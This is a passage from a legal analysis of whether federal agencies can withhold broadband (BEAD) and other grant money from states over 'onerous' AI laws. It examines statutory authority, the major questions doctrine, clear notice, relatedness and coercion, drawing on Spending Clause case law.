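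NTIA has claimed similar power over state laws much closer to its program, which regulate the companies that BEAD pays. Roth has said that the agency will withhold BEAD money from states that enforce net neutrality or require low-cost plans for low-income customers, as New York does. Legal analysts doubted her authority even over those laws, according to Community Networks' *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*. California, disputing such conditions, told Commerce in November that the terms of its $1.4 billion grant were vague and did not override state law (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

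### The major questions doctrine

If a court found the text ambiguous, it might apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to block a plan to move power generation away from coal. McGrail thinks it applies to section 5(a), which would rely on phrases like "public interest" to settle a national argument about AI through a broadband program.

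He acknowledges that courts have mostly applied the doctrine to regulation. But it can also apply to spending. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), which struck down a $430 billion student loan cancellation, the government argued that the doctrine should not cover benefit programs. The Court rejected that argument, noting that control of the purse is among Congress's most important powers. In *Biden v. Missouri*, however, the majority upheld a controversial vaccination requirement affecting millions of workers because it matched what the health department had long done with its funding conditions. NTIA has no comparable history of judging state technology laws.

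In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision, six justices held that a 1977 emergency powers act did not authorize the president to impose tariffs, but only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts wrote that the concern behind the doctrine is especially strong when the executive claims a power as central to Congress as the power of the purse. The three liberal justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent accepted the doctrine but rejected its use in foreign affairs.

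This is fairly good news for the states. Kavanaugh's exception wouldn't help NTIA, because broadband grants are a domestic matter, and the liberal justices' approach would also require the agency to find real support in the text. The states' argument is weaker on the amount of money involved, because $21 billion is far less than the student loan plan cost, and only part of it may be subject to the AI condition. States would have to rely on the political importance of AI regulation as much as on the money. They would probably do better to argue first that the statute is clear, and use the doctrine as a fallback.

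### What courts have done with immigration conditions

The administration has tried to attach immigration conditions to many grants, and the resulting cases are the best guide to how courts would treat an AI condition. In the most important one, twenty states sued the Transportation Department for requiring grant recipients to cooperate with immigration enforcement. Chief Judge John McConnell (2025), in *Memorandum and Order*, asked whether the executive branch could use all federal transportation funding, worth billions of dollars, in this way. On 4 November 2025 he ruled that it could not, on three grounds:

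- The department had exceeded its authority under the statutes that created the grants.
- The condition was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency had not reasoned its way to it properly, in violation of the Administrative Procedure Act.
- The condition violated the Spending Clause.

McConnell's reasoning on the first ground would apply easily to AI. In a passage quoted in FreightWaves' *Judge rejects DOT's immigration enforcement tie*, he wrote that Congress could have tried to tie road money to immigration enforcement, but that without a clear sign it had done so, he would not find that the department held such sweeping power. He struck the condition from all the department's grant agreements and permanently barred the department from imposing it on the states that sued.

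The government appealed to the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, but asked to drop the appeal in January 2026 in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Defendants-Appellants' Assented-to Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal*. The states keep their victory, but no appeals court ruled on McConnell's reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on a related set of conditions in *County of King v. Turner*, in which local governments challenged terms on housing and transportation grants. Among other requirements, recipients could not use the money to promote "gender ideology" or "illegal immigration" and had to check the immigration status of individuals who benefited. A divided panel concluded that the agencies had likely exceeded their authority, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Panel Largely Upholds Block On Feds' Grant Terms*.

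The government won on one point, as the panel let it require compliance with Title VI, the 1964 ban on race discrimination, in programs that receive federal money. PublicCEO's *Santa Clara County and Broad Coalition Win Major Ninth Circuit Decision* (2026) notes that the agencies could not extend their conditions on diversity programs to parts of a local government that receive no federal funding. Congress itself wrote Title VI and applied it to federally funded programs, but no equivalent statute exists for AI. The case is still at a preliminary stage, and the administration has also appealed a later injunction in it, according to the City of San Francisco's *Ninth Circuit protects billions in federal funding to cities and counties*.

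The Second Circuit, which includes New York, considered a narrower problem in November. The Transportation Department wanted to withhold more than $73 million in highway money from New York because the state had issued truck drivers' licenses that outlasted some immigrants' permission to stay. The court found that the regulations in force at the time did not prohibit this (Rahman, 2026, *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers*). Commerce might face the same problem if it penalized states for AI laws under a standard it had not yet published.

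The government's best appellate precedent is a 2020 Second Circuit decision upholding immigration conditions that the Justice Department, during Trump's first term, had added to a policing grant Congress distributes by formula. The court relied partly on a statutory requirement that applicants certify they would comply with all other applicable federal laws. Four other appeals courts ruled against the department, and the Supreme Court never resolved the split. The Second Circuit's approach would not obviously save the AI condition, because a state's initial BEAD proposal certifies only that the state intends to comply with the requirements "under this section", and no federal law requires states to refrain from regulating AI.

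States have mostly won their challenges to immigration conditions on federal grants, but the administration has kept trying after its losses, so they have had to keep suing. Law360's *States Say DHS Tying Grants To Immigration Agenda, Again* reports that in October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia told the federal court in Rhode Island that the administration was still tying some grants to immigration enforcement despite permanent injunctions. The next month, a judge there permanently barred similar conditions on public safety grants, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*.

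### Getting a court to decide

A state challenging the BEAD condition would face obstacles that the states in Rhode Island did not. Subsection (o) exempts NTIA's decisions under the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind most lawsuits against federal agencies. NTIA can therefore adopt the condition without taking public comments, and states probably cannot attack it as arbitrary and capricious. The First Circuit relied on that argument in March 2026 when it mostly upheld an injunction against the administration's broad funding freeze, finding the freeze likely arbitrary and capricious (Clark 2026, *Appeals court upholds most of block on Trump spending freeze*).

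Subsection (n) is a bigger problem for states. It sends all challenges to NTIA's decisions "under this section" to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., so states could not return to McConnell, and rulings from the First and Ninth Circuits would not bind the judge. The court must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud, bias or misconduct. Congress seems to have adapted this list from the Federal Arbitration Act, which sets out when a court may throw out an arbitrator's award. The BEAD list omits the Act's ground for cases where arbitrators "exceeded their powers", and the government can argue that Congress left it out on purpose.

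States could reply that a decision NTIA had no power to make isn't a decision "under this section." Courts sometimes hear such claims even when a statute provides no route for them, but in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court kept that exception very narrow. Texas had objected to a federal license for storing nuclear waste. The Court held that a challenger must show that the agency violated a specific statutory prohibition, and can't use the exception if the law offers another meaningful way to get review. Texas had such a way, because it could have sought to join the licensing proceeding and then appealed.

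A state excluded from BEAD would be in a somewhat better position. The only available review would not let it raise its main argument, so a court might not consider that review meaningful. The state would still need to identify a specific prohibition. The statute specifically requires NTIA to reallocate money by formula and to release it after approval, but it does not expressly forbid NTIA to consider state AI laws. A court could treat those requirements as prohibitions on doing anything else, as the Supreme Court more or less did with the sewage money, or it could require a more explicit prohibition.

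States could also bring constitutional claims, and courts are reluctant to let Congress bar review of those. But states that sue in the federal district court in Washington may not be able to recast their statutory argument as a separation-of-powers claim. In *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), a panel of the D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, held that foreign aid recipients could not turn a claim that the president had disobeyed spending statutes into a constitutional one. A Spending Clause claim that Congress never gave states notice of an AI condition should be safer. The limits on judicial review could therefore make constitutional arguments more important than they would be in an ordinary grant case.

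Two Supreme Court orders from 2025 also complicate the question of which court can hear a challenge. In *Department of Education v. California*, the justices let the government stop paying teacher-training grants. They thought a suit to enforce payment probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract and other money claims against the United States. In *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, researchers had to challenge the termination of their grants in the claims court but could challenge the policy behind the terminations in an ordinary district court.

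The division matters because the claims court can award money but generally cannot strike down a policy. Lower courts are still working out the division's limits. In August 2026 the First Circuit blocked a mass freeze on grants under two Biden-era laws, including the infrastructure act that created BEAD, but also held that courts could not force the agencies to pay the grants out (Guillén 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). The Supreme Court passed up a chance to clarify those limits on 16 November, when it declined to hear a case about canceled grants to University of California researchers (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*).

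For BEAD, much would depend on when a state sued and what it asked for. A challenge to an NTIA notice that makes some states ineligible would look like a challenge to a policy, which favors the district court. A demand for money that Commerce has already obligated would look more like a contract claim. Until NTIA issues a notice, the government can argue that any suit is premature. A state with the better reading of the statute might therefore still wait years for its money, and Bullock thinks that prospect alone could discourage some legislatures from passing AI laws.

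### Discretionary grants

States would avoid many of these difficulties when challenging conditions under Section 5(b) of the order, which covers other agencies' discretionary grants. They should usually find it easier to get into court. The Administrative Procedure Act applies unless Congress has exempted the program, so an agency would have to give a reasoned explanation of why, for example, a state's chatbot law should count against its application for bridge funding. States can normally choose among several district courts, including McConnell's.

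A state may find it harder to win a challenge to conditions on a competitive grant, because there is often no formula to protect its share. In *City of Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit considered a competitive grant for hiring police officers. The Justice Department had given extra points to applicants that chose to focus on illegal immigration or agreed to cooperate with federal immigration officers. The court had earlier rejected the 2017 order against sanctuary cities, but it upheld the scoring because Congress had left the department broad discretion in choosing among applicants and cities could compete without accepting the terms.

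Agencies could copy that method for AI by awarding points to states without "onerous" laws instead of excluding the others. This would be most defensible for grants related to technology, such as funding for AI research or computing facilities. In a competition with many applicants, an agency might not need to announce a condition. A state that lost would then have to prove that its AI law was the reason it lost.

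## Clear notice and a link to the grant's purpose

An agency with authority to add conditions to a grant must still satisfy *Dole*. States must be able to see what they are agreeing to, and each condition must relate to the grant's purpose. Whether a condition meets these requirements depends heavily on its wording, which differs considerably between the Senate's 2025 moratorium and the executive order.

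### Federal grants as contracts

The clear-notice rule comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). A 1975 federal act gave states money for services to people with developmental disabilities and declared that those people had a right to "appropriate treatment" in the setting that least restricted their liberty. Residents of a Pennsylvania institution sued to enforce that right. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had not clearly made the right a condition of the money. The Court compared a federal grant to a contract, in which a state accepts federal terms in return for federal funds. The state must accept those terms voluntarily and knowingly, which it cannot do if it has no way to work out what they are.

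In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), parents who had won a dispute over their son's special education wanted the school district to pay their expert's fees. Federal law let them recover "costs". Three dissenting justices thought the word covered experts' fees, as a congressional report on the bill had said. The majority ruled for the district because the test was "what the States are clearly told", not what members of Congress intended. So a term doesn't bind a state to a reading just because the state could have guessed it.

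The Supreme Court has relied more on the contract analogy in the past two years. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch cited the example of the Cumberland Road, the first major federal highway. In the 1830s the federal government began handing the road over to the states, and Ohio received its section on the condition that it not charge tolls on wagons carrying federal property. When a dispute arose over the exemption, the Court enforced the terms both sides had known when they made the deal.

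Gorsuch returned to the contract analogy in the Supreme Court's *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026). The Court held that a Rastafarian prisoner could not sue the officers who he said had shaved his head, because they had never agreed to face such suits. Gorsuch wrote that courts read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and that Congress must likewise alert recipients clearly to any condition on its money. Three justices dissented. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group, quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's complaint that the majority "supercharges" the analogy and treats a law as "an invitation to be accepted or declined".

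Both cases are about private lawsuits, and both opinions treat the loss of funding as the normal penalty for breaking a condition. They help a state argue that it never agreed to an AI condition, but they would not protect a state that broke a clear one.

### The tax-cut condition of 2021

Courts have applied the rule most strictly to a condition on pandemic aid. In March 2021 Congress provided $195.3 billion to help the states and the District of Columbia recover. A state could not use its share to "directly or indirectly offset" a reduction in net tax revenue from a tax cut, and had to repay any money it used that way. Twenty-one states challenged the condition in cases that reached the appeals courts.

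Money is fungible, so a state that spends federal aid on hospitals can use the money it would otherwise have spent there to cover a tax cut. The act didn't explain when that would count as an indirect offset, and it didn't set a baseline for measuring a reduction in revenue. The Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. Yellen* (2024) gives the example of a state that collected about $15 billion in 2019 and $20 billion in 2020, then changed its taxes so that revenue fell to $15 billion. The state might owe the federal government $5 billion if the baseline were 2020, but it would owe nothing if the baseline were 2019.

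The Treasury Department tried to fix this by regulation. It chose 2019 revenue, adjusted for inflation, as the baseline, and let states pay for tax cuts out of economic growth, other tax increases or certain spending cuts. Three appeals courts still ruled for states:

- The Sixth Circuit's *Commonwealth of Ky. v. Yellen* (2022) held that Treasury could not enforce the condition against Tennessee. The court thought the condition was vague rather than ambiguous. An ambiguous word such as "bank" has two definite meanings to choose between, while a vague one leaves its meaning open. Kentucky lost because Treasury had disavowed the broadest reading and the state offered no evidence of any other harm.
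- The Eleventh Circuit's *State of West Virginia v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2023) went further and held the condition unconstitutional in a case brought by thirteen states. It relied on the missing baseline, the open-ended word "indirectly", and the novelty of a condition that reached every tax a state collects. It did not decide whether any one of these would have been enough.
- The Fifth Circuit agreed with the Eleventh in the case brought by Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The trial judge had found the condition unconstitutional because it prohibited tax cuts altogether. The appeals court found it invalid because it might prohibit them, and the states had no way to tell.

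The Eleventh Circuit refused to rehear its case, with one judge dissenting, according to the National Taxpayers Union. In January 2024 the Justice Department told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, so the Court has not ruled on the issue.

The courts disagreed about whether clear notice is a rule for interpreting statutes or a constitutional limit, which could matter a great deal for broadband money. The Sixth Circuit treated it as a rule of interpretation, under which Congress may pass a vague condition but no one can enforce it against a state. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits treated it as a constitutional limit. Congress has sharply restricted the statutory claims that states can bring over BEAD, and courts are more willing to hear constitutional ones. Under the Sixth Circuit's view, the government could argue that a state's complaint about notice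 is a statutory claim that the court may not consider.

None of these courts required Congress to list every forbidden act. The Eleventh Circuit had earlier upheld a condition that state prisons use the "least restrictive means" when they burden a prisoner's religious practice. That test can be hard to apply to a particular grooming rule, but judges had used it for decades, so a state could look up what it generally required. A state could not do the same for "indirectly offset" because no one had interpreted that phrase before.

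### "Offset" and "onerous"

The word "onerous" in the executive order is at least as open-ended as "offset". An offset is in principle an amount of money that an accountant could calculate given a baseline, but whether an AI law is onerous depends on how much regulation a person thinks is justified. The order's standard, a "minimally burdensome" national framework, doesn't help much because the framework does not exist yet.

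The Fifth Circuit imagined a health grant that forbade states to use the money to "advance injustice", a hypothetical that fits the order better than the court's own case did. The condition would plainly be mandatory, but each new administration could interpret it as it liked, and states could not have predicted those interpretations when they took the money. The court thought such a condition had to be unconstitutional. "Onerous" is somewhat more specific than "injustice" because the order gives two examples of laws that Commerce must identify, but Commerce can choose which other laws count.

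When Colorado's legislators replaced the act that the order criticizes, they could not know whether the new law would be mild enough, because Commerce had not published its list.

Once Commerce publishes its list, a state will know where its existing laws stand, which would be better practical notice than the tax condition gave. But a legislature still would not know whether its next bill would count as onerous, or whether an amendment would get a law off the list, so the cautious course would be to pass nothing. The Fifth Circuit objected to the same effect in the tax case, where an unclear condition was likely to discourage states from cutting taxes that they were free to cut.

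The Senate's moratorium was clearer. It covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Although that wording was broad, a state with a law requiring AI developers to report incidents would have known that the law was covered. Some cases would have been hard, such as a general consumer law that a state mostly enforced against chatbot companies, but a court would probably have treated them like the hard cases under the prison condition.

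The late compromise between Cruz and Blackburn would have made the text harder to defend. It exempted child-safety laws unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Congress would have been asking states to judge whether a burden was disproportionate without telling them what to compare it to, much as it forbade a "reduction" in revenue without choosing a baseline year.

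### Notice from an agency

The administration could argue that NTIA's policy notice will make the conditions clear before any state accepts the remaining money. Several appeals courts have rejected versions of this argument. The main decision is the Fifth Circuit's *Texas Education Agency v. United States Department of Education* (2021).

Laurel Kash, a Texas state agency's director of special education, reported concerns about a federally funded contract, and the agency fired her. The U.S. Education Department ordered Texas to pay her damages under a federal law that protects whistleblowers who work for recipients of federal grants. States are normally immune from such claims, but the department argued that Texas had given up its immunity by taking federal money. The whistleblower law mentioned neither states nor immunity, so the department pointed to a regulation that applied the law's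 requirements to state governments.

The court held that the notice had to come from the statute, for two reasons. An agency that needs a regulation to make a condition clear concedes that Congress left it unclear. And because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, an agency that could create conditions by regulation would be exercising Congress's power.

Courts have long treated giving up immunity as a special subject that requires very plain language, so the 2021 decision did not settle the matter for ordinary grant conditions. The Fifth Circuit extended the decision to those conditions in the Texas tax case. The Eleventh Circuit also quoted it with approval but left agencies more room. Agencies may fill gaps in a condition that a state can already understand from the statute, and states must follow regulations that were in force when they accepted a grant. The Sixth Circuit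 gave an example of such a gap from an earlier case, in which it deferred to a federal agency on whether "medical devices" in the Medicaid rules included incontinence products.

NTIA would have to present its AI condition as a detail of this kind. It could argue that the BEAD statute requires a state's proposed spending to be in the public interest, and that a policy on AI laws merely explains what the public interest involves. But such a policy is hard to call a detail. A state official who read the statute in 2021 could have expected disputes over construction costs or the choice of technology, but could hardly have expected one over a law on chatbots. In the tax cases, the courts found that Congress had given too little notice even though it had written a condition about taxes, whereas it wrote nothing about AI in the BEAD statute.

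The agency might cite *Biden v. Missouri*, the hospital vaccination case, for support because the statute there did not mention vaccines. When the government cited it in the Texas tax case, the Fifth Circuit replied that the justices were deciding whether the health department had authority over hospitals and nursing homes, and had not considered what notice Congress owes to states.

McGrail expects the notice question and the question of NTIA's authority to have the same answer. He says rules can give notice when a statute clearly authorizes them, so a court would first have to decide whether the BEAD statute clearly lets NTIA impose an AI condition. That seems right in most cases. The notice argument is still worth making separately because the limits on judicial review may bar the statutory argument but not the notice argument.

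The rulings from the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits would not bind the federal court in Washington, D.C., which hears BEAD cases. But in a 2019 case about the same whistleblower law that Kash used, a judge on that court held that Congress itself must make the waiver of immunity a condition of federal funds. The government could also try to distinguish the tax cases, because the judges in them stressed that the power to tax is central to a state's existence. A court might be less protective of a state's power to regulate software.

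### Money already promised

Notice also depends on timing. A state can weigh a new condition before accepting new money, but not if the federal government adds the condition after the state has accepted. *Pennhurst* held that Congress may not surprise states with conditions after they have accepted a grant, and Chief Justice John Roberts relied on that principle in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 case on Medicaid.

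Congress can still change the terms on which states receive new money from an existing program, as long as it announces the change plainly. Ohio argued that the federal law on prisoners' religious practice did not clearly apply to programs that existed before it passed. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in 2005 because the text covered "any program or activity" that receives federal assistance.

The Senate's first BEAD draft did not make clear which money its AI condition covered. In *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*, Weiner (2025), a former chief counsel of NTIA, pointed out that the drafters could easily have limited the condition to the new $500 million by referring to the subsection that provided it. She thought their wording suggested a condition on all BEAD money, while Cruz insisted that only states taking the new money were affected. A state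 needs to know the penalty for breaking a condition as well as the condition itself, but lawyers who had read this draft closely disagreed about whether a state that wanted none of the new money was risking its whole grant.

The final Senate draft mostly solved this problem by adding the missing reference. A state that took a share of the $500 million would have known from the statute that it was also putting its old grant at risk. Congress may have been demanding too much, but that objection concerns the pressure on states rather than the notice they received.

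The executive order has a worse timing problem. Weiner notes that every state had an active grant agreement by June 2025 and that none of that funding depended on a state's AI laws. Section 5(a) would add such a condition years after the states agreed to take part and apply it to what was left of their own allocations.

The administration can reasonably reply that a commitment from NTIA never gave states free use of the money, because they could not draw most of it without further approvals. Weiner acknowledges that NTIA can and does impose new terms when it grants those approvals. NTIA rewrote much of the program in June 2025, and the states revised their plans to comply. On this view, each approval is a new agreement, and a state that dislikes the AI term can decline the next agreement.

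This is more convincing for some kinds of terms than for others. States that joined BEAD knew that NTIA would review how they spent the money, so they could expect new rules about bidding or technology. They had much less reason to expect a rule about laws unrelated to their spending plans. The administration would have a stronger case with money that one state gives up and NTIA offers to another, since the second state has not yet accepted it.

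Section 5(b) of the order mostly avoids the timing problem because future discretionary grants are new offers. A state with an offending law would have to sign an agreement not to enforce it before receiving any money. If the agreement named the law, the state would know exactly what it was giving up. But the agency would still need a statute that gives fair warning of such terms, at least in courts that follow the Fifth Circuit.

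### Drinking ages and highway safety

Relatedness has been a much weaker limit. In *Dole*, the link between the condition and the grant was fairly direct. When neighboring states had different drinking ages, young people drove across the border to drink and then drove home. A presidential commission had found that these differences encouraged drunk driving and that only a uniform national age would solve the problem. Rehnquist held that the condition was directly related to safe interstate travel, one of the main purposes of highway spending. South Dakota had not seriously argued otherwise, and the Court declined to define how close a link must be.

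Justice O'Connor dissented on this point. She agreed that Congress may attach conditions to its grants but thought a minimum drinking age had too little to do with building highways. It stopped 19-year-olds from drinking even when they did not plan to drive, and it did nothing about older drunk drivers, who caused most of the harm. She thought Congress could insist that states build safe roads with its money but could not use the money to change state rules in other areas merely because those areas had some distant effect on the roads. She would have asked whether a condition specifies how a state should spend the grant or instead regulates the state.

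O'Connor's test would make most conditions about a state's general laws invalid, and the Court has not adopted it. Since *Dole*, the Court has not struck down any spending condition for lack of relatedness, and lower courts have rarely done so. One exception came in 2017, when a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the first Trump administration's order on sanctuary cities partly because most federal grants had no connection to immigration enforcement. The Ninth Circuit also ruled against the order, but on separation-of-powers grounds. Texas and its allies made an argument much like O'Connor's against the tax condition, claiming that it covered both too much and too little to serve the purposes of pandemic aid. The Fifth Circuit did not need to rule on that argument.

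Courts tend to avoid deciding whether a condition is related to a grant's purpose because the answer depends on how broadly they describe that purpose. If BEAD's purpose is to build networks, few AI laws affect it, but if its purpose is for people to benefit from using those networks, almost any law about the internet does. Sean Conway, a former general counsel of NTIA, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) that the most interesting legal question would be how the agency explains the connection.

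### Three hypothetical state laws

Suppose a state requires internet providers to get a permit before they install network equipment that uses AI to route traffic, and the permit takes a year. This law could directly delay the construction that BEAD pays for, so a condition against it would easily satisfy *Dole*. The condition might even satisfy O'Connor, because it would concern how providers build the networks that the grant funds. McGrail accepts that NTIA may set technical standards for those networks.

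A second state requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. To rely on its argument about broadband demand, the administration would have to show that this reporting duty holds back AI applications so much that the BEAD networks lose customers. There is little evidence that it does, whereas Congress had a commission's findings about young drivers when it passed the drinking-age condition.

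The penalty also doesn't match the harm attributed to the law. Developers sell the same models nationwide, so if California's reporting rules did reduce demand for broadband, they would reduce it in Wyoming too, and withholding money from California would not make up for that. The administration could reply that the drinking-age condition also protected people in neighboring states, and that the penalty is meant to get the law changed. That reply is fair, but it assumes that the law reduces demand.

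A third state requires cryptocurrency exchanges to hold a license. As McGrail pointed out, the same argument about demand would connect this law to broadband. The two laws would be hard to distinguish by data use, since cryptocurrency payments and chatbot answers both need little data. A judge who accepts the link for the AI reporting law would have trouble rejecting it for the cryptocurrency license, and the relatedness requirement would then limit NTIA very little.

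Under the lenient version of the test courts have applied so far, a condition on the AI reporting law could survive, though its link to the grant's purpose would be among the weakest a court has approved. The order makes the condition harder to defend by treating all onerous laws alike. NTIA would have a much better case if it examined state laws one at a time and withheld money only over those that affect the networks.

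The Senate text would have had less trouble with relatedness. Weiner notes that it added $500 million and made AI infrastructure and deployment a permitted use of all BEAD money. Congress would thus have made AI one of the program's purposes, and a condition about state AI laws would fairly clearly have served that purpose. A state seeking federal money for AI computing facilities would struggle to argue that its AI rules are irrelevant. O'Connor would probably still have objected, since a law on chatbots doesn't affect how a state spends money on computing facilities. But Congress, unlike NTIA, can change the purposes it set for the program in 2021.

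McGrail doubts that relatedness will decide a case about the order. A judge who thinks AI policy falls within the purposes of the BEAD statute will probably also find it related to those purposes, and a judge who does not will rule for the states on the statute alone. Relatedness, like notice, matters more if the limits on judicial review prevent courts from hearing the statutory argument.

### Conditions that require unconstitutional acts

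*Dole* also forbids conditions that another part of the Constitution bars. South Dakota thought the Twenty-First Amendment barred the drinking-age condition, but Rehnquist read the limit more narrowly. Under his reading, Congress may not pay states to act unconstitutionally, such as by inflicting cruel and unusual punishment or discriminating against a racial group. A state that raises its drinking age to 21 violates no one's constitutional rights.

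Neither the Senate text nor the order seems to violate this limit. The Constitution does not require states to regulate AI, so a state that repeals or stops enforcing an AI law will normally not violate anyone's rights. McGrail also thinks the limit is unlikely to apply, although he would wait to see the wording of NTIA's notice. A condition could violate the limit if it required states to enforce a law against some AI companies and spare others because of the political views in their models' output, but nothing in the order requires that.

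States might argue instead that the rule against commandeering is the constitutional bar, because the federal government would be dictating what their legislatures may enact. That argument fails as long as a state can refuse the money. It is much stronger if the state has no real choice, and the Fifth Circuit observed in the Texas case that a coercive offer is "virtually the same as a command".

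## When financial pressure becomes compulsion

Any offer of money puts some pressure on a state, and the Supreme Court has never said exactly how much pressure is unconstitutional. It has struck down only one funding condition as coercive, in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where states stood to lose all their federal Medicaid money. The AI conditions put much less money at risk, so states need to explain why a smaller threat should count as compulsion.

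### From payroll taxes to drinking ages

The idea comes from *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937), in which an Alabama company challenged the unemployment tax scheme in the Social Security Act of 1935. The Act taxed employers' payrolls but let them subtract most of the tax if they paid into a state unemployment fund that met federal standards. If a state had no such fund, its employers still paid the full tax and its unemployed workers got nothing. Justia's *Spending For the General Welfare* quotes the argument that the tax and credit were together "weapons of coercion, destroying or impairing the autonomy of the states".

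The Court upheld the scheme 5–4. Justice Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that every conditional tax rebate is a temptation, and that courts would face endless difficulties if they treated temptation as coercion. He accepted that pressure might at some point become compulsion, but he thought this was a question of degree and did not say where that point was.

The Court reused Cardozo's phrase fifty years later in *Dole*. South Dakota argued that the drinking-age condition must be coercive because it had been so successful in getting states to comply. Rehnquist replied that success does not make a condition unconstitutional, and that the 5 percent penalty made the state's argument "more rhetoric than fact" (text reprinted by Teaching American History). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius*, before the Medicaid case no court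 had held that a grant condition coerced a state.

### The Medicaid decision

Medicaid pays for health care for people with low incomes, and the federal government and the states share the cost. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to cover nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty level. The federal government would pay most of the extra cost, an estimated $434 billion by 2020, while the states would pay at least $20 billion. But a state that refused to expand its program could lose both the new money and the federal money for people it already covered.

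Seven justices found this coercive, but they split into two groups. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for himself and two liberal justices, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan. His opinion relied on three features of the condition:

- **Size.** Medicaid accounted for over 20 percent of the average state's budget, and the federal government paid between 50 and 83 percent of the cost. A state that refused therefore risked losing more than 10 percent of its budget. Roberts called this "a gun to the head". He put the money at stake in *Dole* at less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget.
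- **A threat to a separate program.** Roberts saw the expansion as a new program, with its own funding rules and a different package of benefits. Congress was threatening the old program to get states to join the new one.
- **Surprise.** Congress had reserved the right to "alter" or "amend" Medicaid when it created the program. Roberts thought states could not have expected this to include turning a program for particular needy groups into part of a plan for universal coverage. He called the expansion "a shift in kind, not merely degree".

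The second feature is the most disputed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that Congress had amended Medicaid more than 50 times, and that expansions from 1988 to 1990 had added millions of people. Roberts answered that those changes had only adjusted the boundaries of groups that Medicaid already served. It is hard to tell from his opinion how large an adjustment must be to create a new program.

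In a joint dissent, Justices Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed that the condition was coercive, but their reasoning did not depend on the expansion being a separate program. They asked whether states could refuse in practice. Federal taxes make refusal expensive, because residents of a state that turns down a grant still pay for other states' grants and may have to pay again to replace the lost services. Arizona received $5.6 billion a year in federal Medicaid money, equal to about a third of all the state's own spending. The justices also noted that Congress had made no other provision for the poorest adults in states that refused, which suggested Congress thought no state could refuse.

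The two groups also disagreed about the remedy. The joint dissent would have struck down the entire act. Roberts instead let the government withhold only the new money from states that declined to expand, which made the expansion optional. Cruz described his 2025 moratorium as optional in the same way.

### What later courts have required

Several appeals courts treat Roberts's opinion as controlling because its grounds are narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) finds that judges since 2012 have mostly asked three questions, which match his three points fairly closely: whether the condition changes an existing program in kind, whether it threatens other significant grants, and what share of the budget is at risk.

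No court has set out a firm test that requires all three. But a large sum has not been enough to show compulsion without a change in kind. In *Mayhew v. Burwell* (2014), Maine wanted to drop some young adults from Medicaid, which another part of the Affordable Care Act prohibited. The First Circuit ruled against the state because the requirement to keep covering them was not a new program.

A small or moderate sum has also not been enough to show compulsion. When the Second Circuit upheld immigration conditions on policing grants in 2020, it noted that the states did not and could not claim that the grants were a large enough part of their budgets to be coercive. The same year, the Fifth Circuit considered a condition that put just under 10 percent of Louisiana State University's funding at risk, and found it closer to *Dole* than to *NFIB*. That court later wrote that the line between pressure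 and compulsion "lies somewhere between Dole and NFIB", which leaves a wide range unsettled.

The states' best precedents come from trial courts and involve threats to many grants at once. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found a rule on health workers' religious and moral objections coercive. The rule let the health department end all its funding to a recipient over a violation, which threatened "literally all" of the states' federal health money. In 2025 a judge in California ruled against conditions on the University of California. Federal money made up more than half of the university's research funding and nearly a third of its operating budget, and the threat covered research contracts, student aid and Medicaid and Medicare payments together.

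Some courts doubt that the coercion limit applies when a condition only controls how a state spends the grant. The D.C. Circuit, whose rulings bind the court that hears BEAD cases, raised this doubt in 2015 when it upheld restrictions on highway money for states that violated clean air rules. That doubt would not help NTIA, because the AI condition is meant to change states' laws, not to control how they spend broadband money.

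### The shares of state budgets

McGrail estimates that West Virginia's non-deployment funds come to about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget, or some $570 million. He puts the most exposed states at roughly 2 to 3 percent. Even if his estimate is right, West Virginia's share is less than a third of the share at stake in *NFIB*.

That comparison overstates the pressure, because Medicaid money arrives every year and BEAD money arrives once. If West Virginia spent its $570 million over five years, it would have about $114 million a year, or 0.56 percent of its budget, which is only slightly more than the share in *Dole*.

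The new construction round will also shrink the pool. If it costs $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion nationally, and West Virginia's pool shrinks in proportion, the state would have about $320 million to $420 million left, or 1.6 to 2.1 percent of one year's budget. The reduction may be smaller, since Neenan reported that an NTIA slide deck listed only about 477,000 eligible locations, less than half the number used for the upper estimate.

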